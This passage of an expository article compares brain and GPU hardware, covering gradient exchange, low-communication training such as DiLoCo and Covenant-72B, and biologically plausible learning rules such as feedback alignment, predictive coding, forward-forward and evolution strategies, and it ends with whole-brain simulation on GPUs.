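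and the same factors rescale their partial outputs. Chips that hold different parts of a text can therefore share a softmax without sending each other all their scores.

Brains have a local version of this called divisive normalisation. David Heeger proposed it in 1992 to explain why a neuron in visual cortex responds less to its preferred pattern when another pattern overlaps it. In a simple form, a neuron with input $x_i$ responds with

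$$r_i = \frac{x_i}{c + \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j}$$

where the sum covers nearby neurons and $c$ is a constant. Take three neurons with inputs 4, 1 and 1, weights of 1 and $c$ = 2. The first responds with 0.5. If all the inputs become ten times stronger, its response rises only to 0.65, and it is still four times as large as the others. The neurons can therefore represent a pattern in dim or bright light without running out of range.

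Inhibitory neurons are well placed to supply the total. They make up roughly a fifth of the neurons in the cortex, and most have short axons. Many take input from a large number of nearby excitatory cells and inhibit the same cells in return. Some of their synapses open channels that let current leak out of the receiving cell, which reduces the effect of its other inputs roughly as the formula requires. But the formula describes the responses better than anyone has yet explained the circuit. In a spiking neuron, this leak can act more like subtraction than division, and synapses that run short of transmitter may explain part of the effect in visual cortex.

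In a small enough brain, the total can cover a whole stage of processing. A fruit fly's smell system sorts its input into about 50 clusters, and some inhibitory neurons reach nearly all of them.

Summing activity across the human cortex wouldn't need many long axons. If a neuron can add 10,000 inputs, three stages of adding are enough for 16 billion neurons, and only about 1.6 million cells would have to send signals beyond their own neighbourhood. But three stages to compute the total and three to send it back, at ten milliseconds each, take 60 milliseconds before counting travel time, and each stage adds noise. That might be good enough for something slow, such as overall alertness. A transformer with a hundred layers normalises its activations at least a hundred times for each token, which would take a brain at least six seconds by this method.

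### Exchanging gradients

Training on many chips requires exchanging much more detailed information. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the model, processes its own share of the batch and calculates a gradient, a list with one number for each weight showing how a change in that weight would affect the error. The GPUs have to average their gradients before they update the weights, or the copies would drift apart.

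They do this with an operation called all-reduce. One common version arranges $N$ chips in a ring and cuts each gradient into $N$ pieces. In every round, each chip passes one piece to the next chip, which adds its own numbers to it. After $N-1$ rounds, each chip has the complete total for one piece, and another $N-1$ rounds carry the totals to everyone. If the gradient takes up $G$ bytes, each chip sends

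$$\frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,G$$

The traffic per chip is $G$ with two chips and $1.97\,G$ with 72, and it never reaches $2G$. Adding chips barely increases this traffic but requires more rounds, so large clusters usually combine gradients within small groups first.

A model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients, so each chip in a large ring sends about 280 gigabytes:

| Link | Speed in each direction | Time for one all-reduce | Tokens that take as long to process |
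|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's link within a rack | 1.5 terabytes per second as revised (1.8 as first announced) | 0.19 seconds (0.16) | 16,000 (13,000) |
| 400-gigabit data-centre network | 50 gigabytes per second | 5.6 seconds | 470,000 |
| 1-gigabit internet line | 0.125 gigabytes per second | 37 minutes | 190 million |

The last column follows from the fact that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. With $P$ weights, $T$ tokens, arithmetic speed $S$ and link speed $B$, the calculation takes $6PT/S$ seconds and the exchange $4P/B$. The two are equal when

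$$T = \frac{2S}{3B}$$

The size of the model cancels out. In the earlier training example, each GPU processed about 16,000 tokens per update. That is just enough on the rack link at Rubin's peak 4-bit speed, and far too few on the other links.

Real systems split the gradients among GPUs. One GPU couldn't hold everything needed to train this model anyway, because training requires several extra numbers for every weight. If the 72 GPUs in a rack share one copy of the model, each exchanges only about 2 gigabytes of gradients with its counterparts in other racks, which takes 0.08 seconds on the data-centre network. The whole rack then shares the work of processing the 470,000 tokens, or about 6,500 per GPU, though sharing a copy creates more traffic inside the rack. Software also sends the gradients for the last layers, which are ready first, while the GPU is still calculating the rest.

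A brain has one copy of its weights, so it has no gradients to average. Exchanging that much detail between its two hemispheres would be slow. The corpus callosum has roughly 200 million axons, which together could carry about 20 gigabits per second at Laughlin and Sejnowski's upper limit for each axon. At that rate, sending one 4-bit number for each of a hemisphere's 75 trillion cortical synapses would take over four hours.

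Cortical areas communicate much less. An average area has about 44 million neurons but sends only about 6,200 axons to a typical other area in the same hemisphere, so it can pass on only a tiny part of its activity. Laughlin and Sejnowski suggest that this may be enough to coordinate distant areas.

### Training that synchronises rarely

GPUs joined by slow links can exchange updates less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". It divides the chips into $M$ groups, each with its own copy of the model, and each group trains alone for $H$ steps. If they all start from weights $\theta$ and group $m$ ends with $\theta_m$, the average difference is

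$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

Subtracting $\Delta$ from $\theta$ would average the groups' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, which repeats part of the previous updates and produces better models. Every group then starts again from the resulting weights.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, which trains a model on data that has to stay on people's devices. Exchanging updates every $H$ steps cuts traffic by a factor of about $H$. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of groups, because each one trains without the others' latest changes. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing computing power by 1.5.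 If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, they would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster to get the same result.

DiLoCo still makes groups wait for one another at every exchange. Its 2026 successor, Decoupled DiLoCo, removes most of this waiting. It splits the weights into 24 fragments and sends one at each step while training continues. A central program combines fragments from whichever groups are ready, and a group that has fallen behind catches up later. Ordinary data-parallel training of a model with 5 billion weights across eight data centres, with one second of calculation per step, would need links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips calculating 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates would need 0.84 gigabits per second, about 236 times less.

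Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Douillard reports that this was more than 20 times faster than conventional training. The paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones on text, but slightly worse at first on images:

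| Model and training data | Text: conventional | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: conventional | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, 26 billion tokens | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion weights, 72 billion tokens | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion weights, 141 billion tokens | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion weights, 1.3 trillion tokens | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

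The figures are average benchmark scores. Longer training seems able to close the gap on images (last row), but individual scores vary enough between runs that differences of about a point may mean little.

Groups can also send their updates in fewer bits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* tested this on a 2-billion-weight model. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 raised the error on new text by only 0.09%, but going to 2 raised it by 32%. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated sending updates over long-distance fibre and found that a 70-million-weight language model tolerated a single bit per number early in training. The same encoding failed on a tiny network trained to completion, so the tolerance probably doesn't last throughout training.

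Reddy's simulations also show how small differences between copies of a network can build up. When the hub kept an exact update and the sites received one rounded to 4 bits, the tiny network's error was 1.8% higher than normal after 40 rounds and 86% higher after 640. Making the hub apply the rounded update too fixed the problem by keeping all the copies identical. Losing a site's update entirely in 2% of rounds did much less harm.

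*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over the ordinary internet by combining rare exchanges with much stronger compression. The run covered 1.1 trillion tokens and had up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Blackwell-generation GPUs. Contributors exchanged updates every 30 steps. They sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This averages 0.22 bits per weight, 146 times less than sending every number at 32 bits, or about 2 gigabytes for the whole model. Contributors saved what they had left out and added it to later updates. Each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication.

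The model got 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, it got 80.6%, compared with LLaMA's 84.3%. These scores show that a fairly large model can learn this way, but they can't be used to measure how much the compression reduced quality, because the two models used different training data.

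Low-communication methods have been used to train larger models. 0G, which promotes a rival system called DiLoCoX, lists a model with 107 billion weights and a communication efficiency 357 times that of all-reduce. At the end of 2025, though, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models. Covenant-72B, which finished later, used a similar amount to those internet runs. Epoch AI expected gathering enough chips to be a bigger obstacle than bandwidth.

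Some designs do not require exact agreement between copies. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), groups keep mixing their weights so that the copies stay close without fully synchronising. The chips spend less time waiting, and the models are comparable, or nearly comparable, to DiLoCo's.

### Broadcast signals

Sending one signal to every part of a network takes far less communication than sending each part its own. Brains broadcast shared signals with neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs or how readily synapses strengthen and weaken. Dopamine is the best known. The human midbrain has roughly half a million dopamine neurons, whose axons branch extensively. In rats, the branches of a single axon total about half a metre. Much of the dopamine drifts through the surrounding tissue, so an axon can influence cells without a separate synapse on each.

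Many dopamine neurons fire a burst after an unexpected reward and pause when an expected reward fails to arrive. If this signal had eight levels and changed ten times a second, it would carry only 30 bits per second, however many cells received it. Its effects often last for seconds or longer, so it matters little if arrival times differ by a few tens of milliseconds. Noradrenaline, which affects alertness, comes largely from a brainstem cluster of some tens of thousands of neurons whose axons reach most of the brain.

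Treating dopamine as a uniform broadcast is a simplification. Dopamine neurons differ in what they respond to, the amount released varies between regions, and cells with different receptors can react to the same dopamine in opposite ways. Even so, the signal is far too coarse to give each of 150 trillion synapses its own instruction. Whether a brain could learn complex skills from such a signal depends on what each synapse can compute locally.

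Broadcasting is easy for GPUs as well. If every chip that has a number passes it to one that doesn't, the number reaches 10,000 chips in 14 rounds. Training programs use broadcasts to scale down an unusually large update, for example. But within a rack, the links are fast enough to send a separate number for every weight, so engineers have little reason to restrict learning to one shared signal.

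### Distance compared with speed

Faster links can't remove the delay between distant data centres. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to cross 4,000 kilometres, about as long as some spikes take to cross a brain. In that time, a cortical neuron that fires 1.2 times a second has only a 2% chance of firing, while a Rubin GPU can do 700 trillion operations. Relative to the speed of its parts, a cluster that spans a continent is far more spread out than a brain.

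Engineers have responded by having neighbouring processors communicate heavily while distant groups exchange occasional, compressed updates, an arrangement that resembles the cortex. The groups in DiLoCo still keep nearly the same weights, though, whereas cortical areas specialise in different tasks and don't need matching weights.

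## Learning rules and the cost of sending errors backwards

Cortical areas can work together without matching weights, but backpropagation, the rule that trains nearly all artificial networks, has to send errors backwards through the same weights that carried activations forwards. A GPU can do this by reading the stored weights in a different order, but nobody has shown how living tissue could do it exactly.

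Researchers call the underlying problem credit assignment. An output unit's error is easy to measure because training supplies the right answer. Units in earlier layers have no such target, so a learning rule has to determine whether each one's activity should have been higher or lower.

### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

Suppose a network turns its input $x$ into hidden activations $h$, and those into an output $y$:

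$$h = f(W_1 x), \qquad y = W_2 h$$

If the right answer is $t$, the error is $e = y - t$. To reduce the squared error, backpropagation changes the two tables of weights by

$$\Delta W_2 = -\eta\, e\,h^{\top}, \qquad \delta = (W_2^{\top} e)\odot f'(W_1 x), \qquad \Delta W_1 = -\eta\,\delta\,x^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $f'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. The list $\delta$ contains each hidden unit's share of the error.

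Suppose a network has one input of 2 and two hidden units with incoming weights of 0.5 and 1, so their activations are 1 and 2. If their outgoing weights are 3 and −1, the output is 3 − 2 = 1. If the right answer is 2, the error is 1 − 2 = −1. Sending the error back means multiplying it by each outgoing weight, which gives $\delta$ = (−3, 1). The first unit's incoming weight should therefore go up and the second's should go down. Both units contributed to the same error, so their outgoing weights are needed to work out that they require opposite corrections.

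In a deeper network, the middle step repeats for every layer. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, another pair when the error comes back, and a third when the GPU calculates the weight's change. These are the six operations per weight for each token in the earlier training estimates.

### Four demands on the hardware

**The weight transport problem.** The backward pass uses $W_2^{\top}$, which is $W_2$ with its rows and columns swapped. A GPU has to fetch the weights again for this pass, but it doesn't need a second copy, and all the examples in a large batch share the fetch. A synapse works in only one direction, because the axon's ending releases the transmitter and the receiving cell has the receptors. Other neurons could carry errors back, but their synapses would have to match the strengths of the forward ones and keep matching as those change.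 This is called the weight transport problem. Cortex has many connections from later areas to earlier ones, but Hinton points out that they don't mirror the forward connections. They form loops in which activity passes through about half a dozen cortical layers before it returns to where it started.

**Stored activations.** The weight changes use $x$ and $h$, so the hardware has to keep them until the error arrives. With 100 layers and 16,000 tokens, storing one list of 8,000 16-bit activations per layer for each token takes 26 gigabytes, about 9% of a Rubin's memory. Transformers keep several such lists per layer, though software can discard some and recalculate them later. A neuron's voltage fades in about ten milliseconds, and new input soon replaces the old activity. Synapses may keep chemical traces of recent activity for longer, but Hinton finds no convincing evidence that cortex stores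 activities for a later backward pass.

Backpropagation sends errors back in a separate phase that leaves the activations unchanged. This suits GPUs, which already run one kernel after another, but an animal can't stop seeing while it learns from the previous moment. Firing rates also can't be negative, so they can't directly represent negative errors.

**Backpropagation requires exact knowledge of the forward calculation.** The derivatives are correct only if $W_2$ and $f'$ describe what the network did. Software has access to every number and can compute the derivatives automatically. The forward calculation is harder to know exactly in brain tissue, where synapses fail at random and dendrites combine inputs in complicated ways. Analog chips whose exact behavior is unknown have the same problem, so Hinton's mortal computation, which uses such hardware, needs a different learning rule.

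### Feedback through other weights

Feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2014, avoids weight transport by sending errors back through a fixed random table $B$:

$$\delta = (B\,e)\odot f'(W_1 x)$$

This works because the random feedback changes $W_1$, which gives the hidden activations a pattern that depends on $B$. $W_2$ learns from those activations, so it gradually comes to resemble $B^{\top}$, and the errors sent through $B$ then push the hidden units in roughly the right direction. A physical network no longer has to copy weights, though it still needs stored activations and a backward phase. A GPU gains nothing, because it does the same arithmetic and also has to store and fetch $B$.

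In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on ImageNet using locally connected networks. They also tested target propagation, in which feedback connections learn to reverse each layer's calculation and so carry desired activities instead of errors.

| Learning rule | First guess wrong | Right answer not in top five |
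|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, shared weights | 63.9% | 40.2% |
| Backpropagation, separate weights | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| Feedback alignment, separate weights | 93.1% | 82.5% |
| Best target propagation, separate weights | 98.3% | 94.6% |

Random guessing would get the first answer wrong 99.9% of the time, so target propagation learned very little. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, some of the alternatives had come fairly close to backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues chose architectures that suited target propagation and then tuned each rule separately. This makes target propagation's poor result stronger evidence against it, but feedback alignment might have done better in a network designed for it.

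Feedback weights can also learn to match the forward ones. In a rule that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack described in 1994, both tables receive the same changes and slowly shrink:

$$W_2 \leftarrow (1-\lambda)W_2 - \eta\,e\,h^{\top}, \qquad B \leftarrow (1-\lambda)B - \eta\,h\,e^{\top}$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that any mismatch between $B$ and $W_2^{\top}$ is multiplied by $1-\lambda$ at each update. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, it halves about every 700 updates. Each synapse needs only the signals at its own two ends. In 2019, Mohamed Akrout and colleagues used this rule and a related one to train networks on ImageNet, and came close to backpropagation's performance. But those networks shared weights across positions and still had a separate backward phase.

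The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a version for spiking neurons. Random fluctuations in activity reveal which connections are mismatched, so distant synapses can align without communicating directly. The demand for weight transport may therefore be easier to meet than the other three, provided the brain has suitable pairs of forward and feedback connections.

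### Broadcasting the error

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every hidden layer instead of passing it back one layer at a time. Each hidden layer $k$ receives the error through its own random matrix $B_k$, so all the layers can learn at once. Dopamine also broadcasts a signal, but it sends much the same one to many cells, whereas this broadcast contains a number for every output, and each neuron weights those numbers differently.

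The extra connections can be a problem even for a computer. Bartunov and colleagues couldn't run direct feedback alignment on ImageNet because it exceeded their GPU's 16 gigabytes of memory. Their first layer has about 150,000 units, so connecting it to 1,000 outputs takes 150 million feedback weights.

*Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, from May 2026, replaces the random tables with measured correlations. Suppose the network gives the possible answers probabilities $p$, and $t$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the rest. The broadcast signal, or score, is $s = p - t$. If a network made the best possible predictions, its remaining errors would be unrelated to anything it could calculate from the input. A correlation between a hidden activation and the score therefore means that the network could still improve. Each layer keeps a running average $R_k$ of these correlations and uses it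 to weight the score:

$$R_k \leftarrow \rho R_k + (1-\rho)\,h_k s^{\top}, \qquad q_k = R_k s, \qquad \Delta W_k = -\eta\,(q_k \odot f'_k)\,h_{k-1}^{\top}$$

The number $\rho$ sets how slowly the average changes. Neuroscientists call this kind of update a three-factor rule, because each weight changes by the product of the sending unit's activity, the receiving unit's sensitivity and a broadcast signal.

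A task with ten categories gives only ten numbers to broadcast, which limits what a wide layer can learn from them. An expanded version triples the signal by multiplying the score by the network's own probabilities in two different arrangements. The table gives the percentage of test images that small convolutional networks classified correctly:

| Learning rule | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (200 categories) |
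|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 78.5% | 39.9% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 65.3% | 17.5% |
| Score broadcast | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Score broadcast, expanded | 70.0% | 31.4% |

Feedback based on measured correlations works clearly better than random feedback, but its gap to backpropagation grows with a better network. On CIFAR-10, a wide 20-layer network got 94.5% with backpropagation and 75.9% with an extended form of score broadcast. A more brain-like network, with recurrent connections, separate weights at each position and a batch size of one, reached 72.0%. So a network can learn with this rule under several biological constraints at once, at least on small images.

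On a GPU, broadcasting can save up to a third of the arithmetic in wide layers, because errors no longer pass through the full tables of weights. The saving depends on having few outputs. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens and 8,000 activations per layer would need 800 million feedback weights for each layer, over 12 times as many as an 8,000-by-8,000 table of forward weights. Compressing the score before broadcasting it would reduce that number.

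### Networks that settle

Predictive coding lets errors spread through the network's ordinary activity. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network has an energy equal to half the sum of the squared prediction errors. Ignoring the nonlinear function, these errors are

$$\epsilon_k = h_k - W_k h_{k-1}$$

Learning then goes like this:

1. The network processes an input in the usual way. All the predictions are exact, so every $\epsilon_k$ is zero.
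2. A small force of strength $\beta$ pushes the output towards the right answer, which creates an error in the last layer.
3. Every hidden layer adjusts its activity to reduce the errors on both sides of it, $\Delta h_k \propto -\epsilon_k + W_{k+1}^{\top}\epsilon_{k+1}$, and repeats this until the activity stops changing.
4. Each weight changes by the product of the error at one end and the activity at the other, $\Delta W_k = (\eta/\beta)\,\epsilon_k h_{k-1}^{\top}$.

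Once the network has settled, $\epsilon_k = W_{k+1}^{\top}\epsilon_{k+1}$, which is how backpropagation passes errors from layer to layer, so a small push produces nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. A physical network doesn't have to store activations separately, because the activity is still there when the error arrives. But the errors still pass through the transposed weights $W_{k+1}^{\top}$, so standard predictive coding doesn't solve weight transport.

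Equilibrium propagation, from Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio, applies the same idea to any system that settles into a state of low energy $E$. The system settles once freely and once with the output nudged, and each weight changes according to the difference:

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{\beta}\left(\frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\bigg|_{\text{nudged}} - \frac{\partial E}{\partial W}\bigg|_{\text{free}}\right)$$

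In a network of adjustable resistors, the adjustment to each resistor depends only on the voltage across it in the two states. Resistors also conduct equally well in both directions, so the forward and backward weights match automatically. Researchers have built such networks, though only very small ones.

Larger predictive coding networks have also been difficult to simulate. Until recently, the best results for predictive coding were on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a 10-layer convolutional network on the full ImageNet. The right answer was missing from its top five guesses for 13.2% of test images, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained with backpropagation. Its first guess was wrong for 33.8% of images, compared with 32.4%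 with backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks usually held the output at the right answer, but nudging the output slightly worked significantly better on a harder set of images. The best results came from letting the network settle twice, once with a nudge towards the right answer and once with a nudge away from it.

This settling takes a lot of computation on a GPU. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of steps was about the number of layers, because an error needs that many steps to travel from the output to the first layer. If each step recalculates every prediction and sends every error back one layer, two rounds of ten steps take roughly 14 times as much arithmetic as backpropagation. A version that settles only once would take about seven times as much as backpropagation, and its top five guesses missed the correct label for 14.0% of images.

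In brain tissue, all the layers could settle at once. Ten steps of ten milliseconds each would take a tenth of a second, which fits between two eye movements if the scene holds still. Bartunov and colleagues nevertheless think settling is probably too slow for a brain that has to act in real time.

Other recent work aims to train deeper networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) covers networks of more than 100 layers. Kerjan and colleagues describe a method that reached 128 layers by adding scaling factors to the energy, but on simple pictures of digits and clothing. Another method made simulations more than 100 times faster by adjusting the errors directly instead of the activities. In *Towards implementing deep learning in analog hardware using forward mode predictive coding*, Turek (2026) designed a variant of predictive coding for analog circuits and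 tested it on small tasks such as predicting video frames, but doesn't expect it to be inherently faster than backpropagation on digital chips.

### Learning with forward passes only

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm removes the backward pass completely. Each layer learns to tell real data from false data by its goodness, the sum of its squared activations $y_i$. The layer turns this into a probability that the data are real:

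$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i y_i^2 - \theta\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a weight from sender $j$ to receiver $i$, the change is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = 2\eta\,(1-p)\,y_i x_j \ \text{ for real data}, \qquad \Delta w_{ij} = -2\eta\,p\,y_i x_j \ \text{ for false data}$$

The first change is Hebb's rule multiplied by a number that the whole layer shares, and the second has the opposite sign. The layer scales its activations to a standard length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could get the goodness from their length without learning any new features.

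To teach the network to recognise digits, Hinton wrote a label into ten pixels at the edge of each image. Images with the correct label served as real data, and those with a wrong label as false data. A network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units got 1.36% of the MNIST test digits wrong after 60 epochs (passes through the training set). Backpropagation takes about 20 epochs to do as well. The most accurate way to classify a new digit is to run the network with each of the ten labels and pick the label that gives the highest total goodness.

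The algorithm doesn't need reversed weights or stored activations. It also works if an unknown component sits between two layers, because nothing has to be sent back through it. Its weakness is that later layers can't influence what earlier layers learn. Hinton's solution is a recurrent version in which each layer also gets input from the one above. This version got 1.31% of the digits wrong, but needed several steps for each image.

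Forward-forward's two forward passes and two weight updates take eight operations per weight, compared with six for backpropagation. It also ran for three times as many epochs on this task, so it used roughly four times as much arithmetic. Hinton doesn't expect it to replace backpropagation where power is plentiful. He thinks it is most useful as a model of learning in cortex and as a learning rule for low-power analog chips.

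Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025), in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm*, point out that an analog circuit can do the forward pass efficiently, but storing its activations for a backward pass means converting them to digital form. The converters take up most of the chip's area and power. Their version of forward-forward also makes each activation 0 or 1 at random, so computing a matrix product only requires adding up the weights of the active units, as in a brain. It was nearly as accurate as ordinary forward-forward on small images. They estimate that it would use about a tenth of the energy on hardware that they haven't yet built.

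### A rule with no backward pass that still wastes a GPU

A simpler way to learn is to change the weights at random and keep the changes that help. Evolution strategies do this with a population of $N$ altered copies of a network. If copy $i$ has the random changes $\sigma E_i$, where $\sigma$ now sets their size, and gets a score $F_i$, then

$$W \leftarrow W + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i E_i$$

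Random weight changes in high-scoring copies of the network count for more, so on average the weights move in a direction that improves the score. This method has none of backpropagation's four requirements. Chips also exchange very little data. Each one can recreate the others' random changes from a shared starting number, so they send only their scores instead of using an all-reduce on full gradients.

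This looks ideal for a GPU until we count memory traffic. Normally, a batch of inputs shares every fetched weight, but here each copy has its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, calculate that for an $m$-by-$m$ table of 16-bit weights, the arithmetic intensity is

$$\frac{m}{m+2}$$

This is always below one operation per byte, however large the population, while an H100 needs about 300 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

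Their solution, called EGGROLL, is to give the random changes a simpler structure. Instead of drawing a separate number for every weight, each copy draws two lists, $a$ and $b$, and changes each weight by the product of one number from each. For an input $x$,

$$(W + \sigma\,a b^{\top})\,x = Wx + \sigma\,a\,(b^{\top}x)$$

All the copies share the large product with $W$, and $b^{\top}x$ is a single number. For a table 8,192 wide, each copy needs 16,384 numbers of its own instead of 67 million. Reaching 300 operations per byte then takes a batch of 352 copies, compared with 324 inputs when the model runs normally.

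On a layer of this size, EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of running the network without training it, more than a hundred times as fast as evolution strategies that change every weight separately. Each copy's change is low-rank, meaning that it is built from far fewer random numbers than there are weights, but the sum over a large population can still alter the weights in any direction.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated how much accuracy the low-rank changes lose. For a table 4,096 wide, the changes add only 0.098% to the sampling variance. In special cases they push weights away from a good solution, but this doesn't happen if the score is a quadratic function of the weights. The main problem is that evolution strategies are very noisy even without low-rank changes. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, even a million random directions leave an expected squared error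 about 17 times the squared size of the gradient. Each test of a copy yields one score, while backpropagation calculates a separate number for every weight.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model using only whole numbers, with a population of about a million. The model predicted text better than a transformer of the same depth and width trained with plain backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58), but training it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours.

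EGGROLL is more competitive when a model already works and only needs adjusting. With the same hardware and time, it raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle to 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. EGGROLL uses less memory, so the GPU could generate 1,024 answers at once instead of 64. Kaya and Hashemi later halved the number of tests for each random change, which gave significantly better results for the same running time in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

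A brain can't use a population this way because it has one set of synapses and can test only one change at a time. At three tests per second, a million tests would take about four days and produce a single update.

### Does cortex approximate backpropagation?

Almost any successful learning rule resembles backpropagation to some extent. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta w$ and the gradient is $g$, the network's error changes by about $g \cdot \Delta w$, so the error falls only if the changes point at least partly against the gradient. Score broadcast meets this condition, and its changes partly agree with backpropagation's throughout training. Researchers disagree about how closely synapses in cortex follow the gradient, and whether neurons there get individual error signals from later stages.

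The main argument that brains learn by sending errors backwards, as backpropagation does, is that people can learn complicated skills their ancestors never needed. Bartunov and colleagues take this as a sign that the brain has a powerful general-purpose learning rule. They also found that the cruder rules they tested scaled badly. Hinton, however, considers backpropagation implausible as a model of cortex, despite years of effort to find a way for neurons to do it. He finds backpropagation through time, which sends errors back through earlier moments of a sequence, especially implausible.

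Dendrites may remove the need for separate phases. The main excitatory neurons of the cortex get most of their forward input near the cell body and much of their feedback on distant dendritic branches. A neuron could therefore receive ordinary input and learning signals at the same time, in different places.

Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, tested this in mice. Researchers normally don't know how a particular neuron's activity affects an animal's success, so they can't tell what its error signal should be. In this study, they chose that relationship themselves. They picked two groups of four or five neurons in each mouse and used the difference between the groups' activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. The mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle, which required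 the first group to be more active relative to the second.

They then measured calcium signals near the cell bodies and in the distant dendrites, and looked for moments when a dendrite's signal was stronger or weaker than expected from the cell body's signal. When the error was falling, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and weak in the harmful ones. When the error was rising, the pattern reversed. This happened in all six mice. A single broadcast signal should have affected both groups in the same way, especially as their neurons were mixed in the same tissue.

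In another set of mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the distant dendrites. The error signals disappeared and the mice learned less well. According to MIT, where the team worked, neuroscientists had doubted that living cells were precise enough to send such tailored signals to individual neurons.

The experiment is good evidence that cortex does not learn only from a uniform signal such as reward, but it is weaker evidence for backpropagation. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. The signals were also faint. A computer using them to predict success or failure before a trial ended was right only 57% of the time, when chance was 50%. Inhibiting the dendrites may have disrupted the neurons' normal activity as well as their learning, and nobody has yet shown that these signals change synapses.

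The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, which makes them more like output units than hidden ones. Nearby neurons whose activity was correlated with either group showed the same pattern, so the signals weren't limited to the chosen neurons. But the source of the signals is still unknown, and the experiment didn't trace an error back through several stages of processing, which is what makes backpropagation so effective in deep networks.

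## Running each kind of network on the other kind of hardware

If hardware determines which networks run efficiently, moving a network to the other kind of hardware should change the resources it needs in a predictable way. A brain-like network on a GPU should fill the memory with the addresses of its synapses and leave most of the arithmetic circuits idle. An AI model on a chip that stores each weight beside the circuit that uses it should need much less energy to process a single input than it would on a GPU. But it should lose that advantage in large batches, and a big model shouldn't fit on the chip.

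Engineers have tried running each kind of network on the other kind of hardware. The results are harder to interpret than those of a controlled experiment, because the machines also differ in age and in how well their software suits them.

### Simulating a whole brain

Most large simulations of brain tissue reduce each neuron to a leaky voltage with a firing threshold. The simulation advances in steps of a millisecond or less.

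In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu, Du and colleagues (2022) built a network of this kind from scans of one team member's brain. It had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, spread over 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. Simulating one second of activity took 65 seconds when neurons fired 7 times per second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Limits on memory access and communication kept the average cortical neuron to 1,000 synapses, about a seventh of the usual estimate.

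Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the published timings suggests that 45 to 50 of the 65 seconds would remain if no neuron fired, so most of the time was spent updating silent neurons and coordinating the steps. Each GPU handled only about 370 million synaptic events per second. If every event needed a separate 32-byte block of memory, that would use only 12 of the 819 gigabytes per second that the chip can read. The GPUs probably spent much of the time waiting for messages and scattered reads, which the roofline doesn't take into account. If each GPU used 250 watts, a simulated second would take about 230 megajoules, 11 million times the 20 joules a brain uses in that time.

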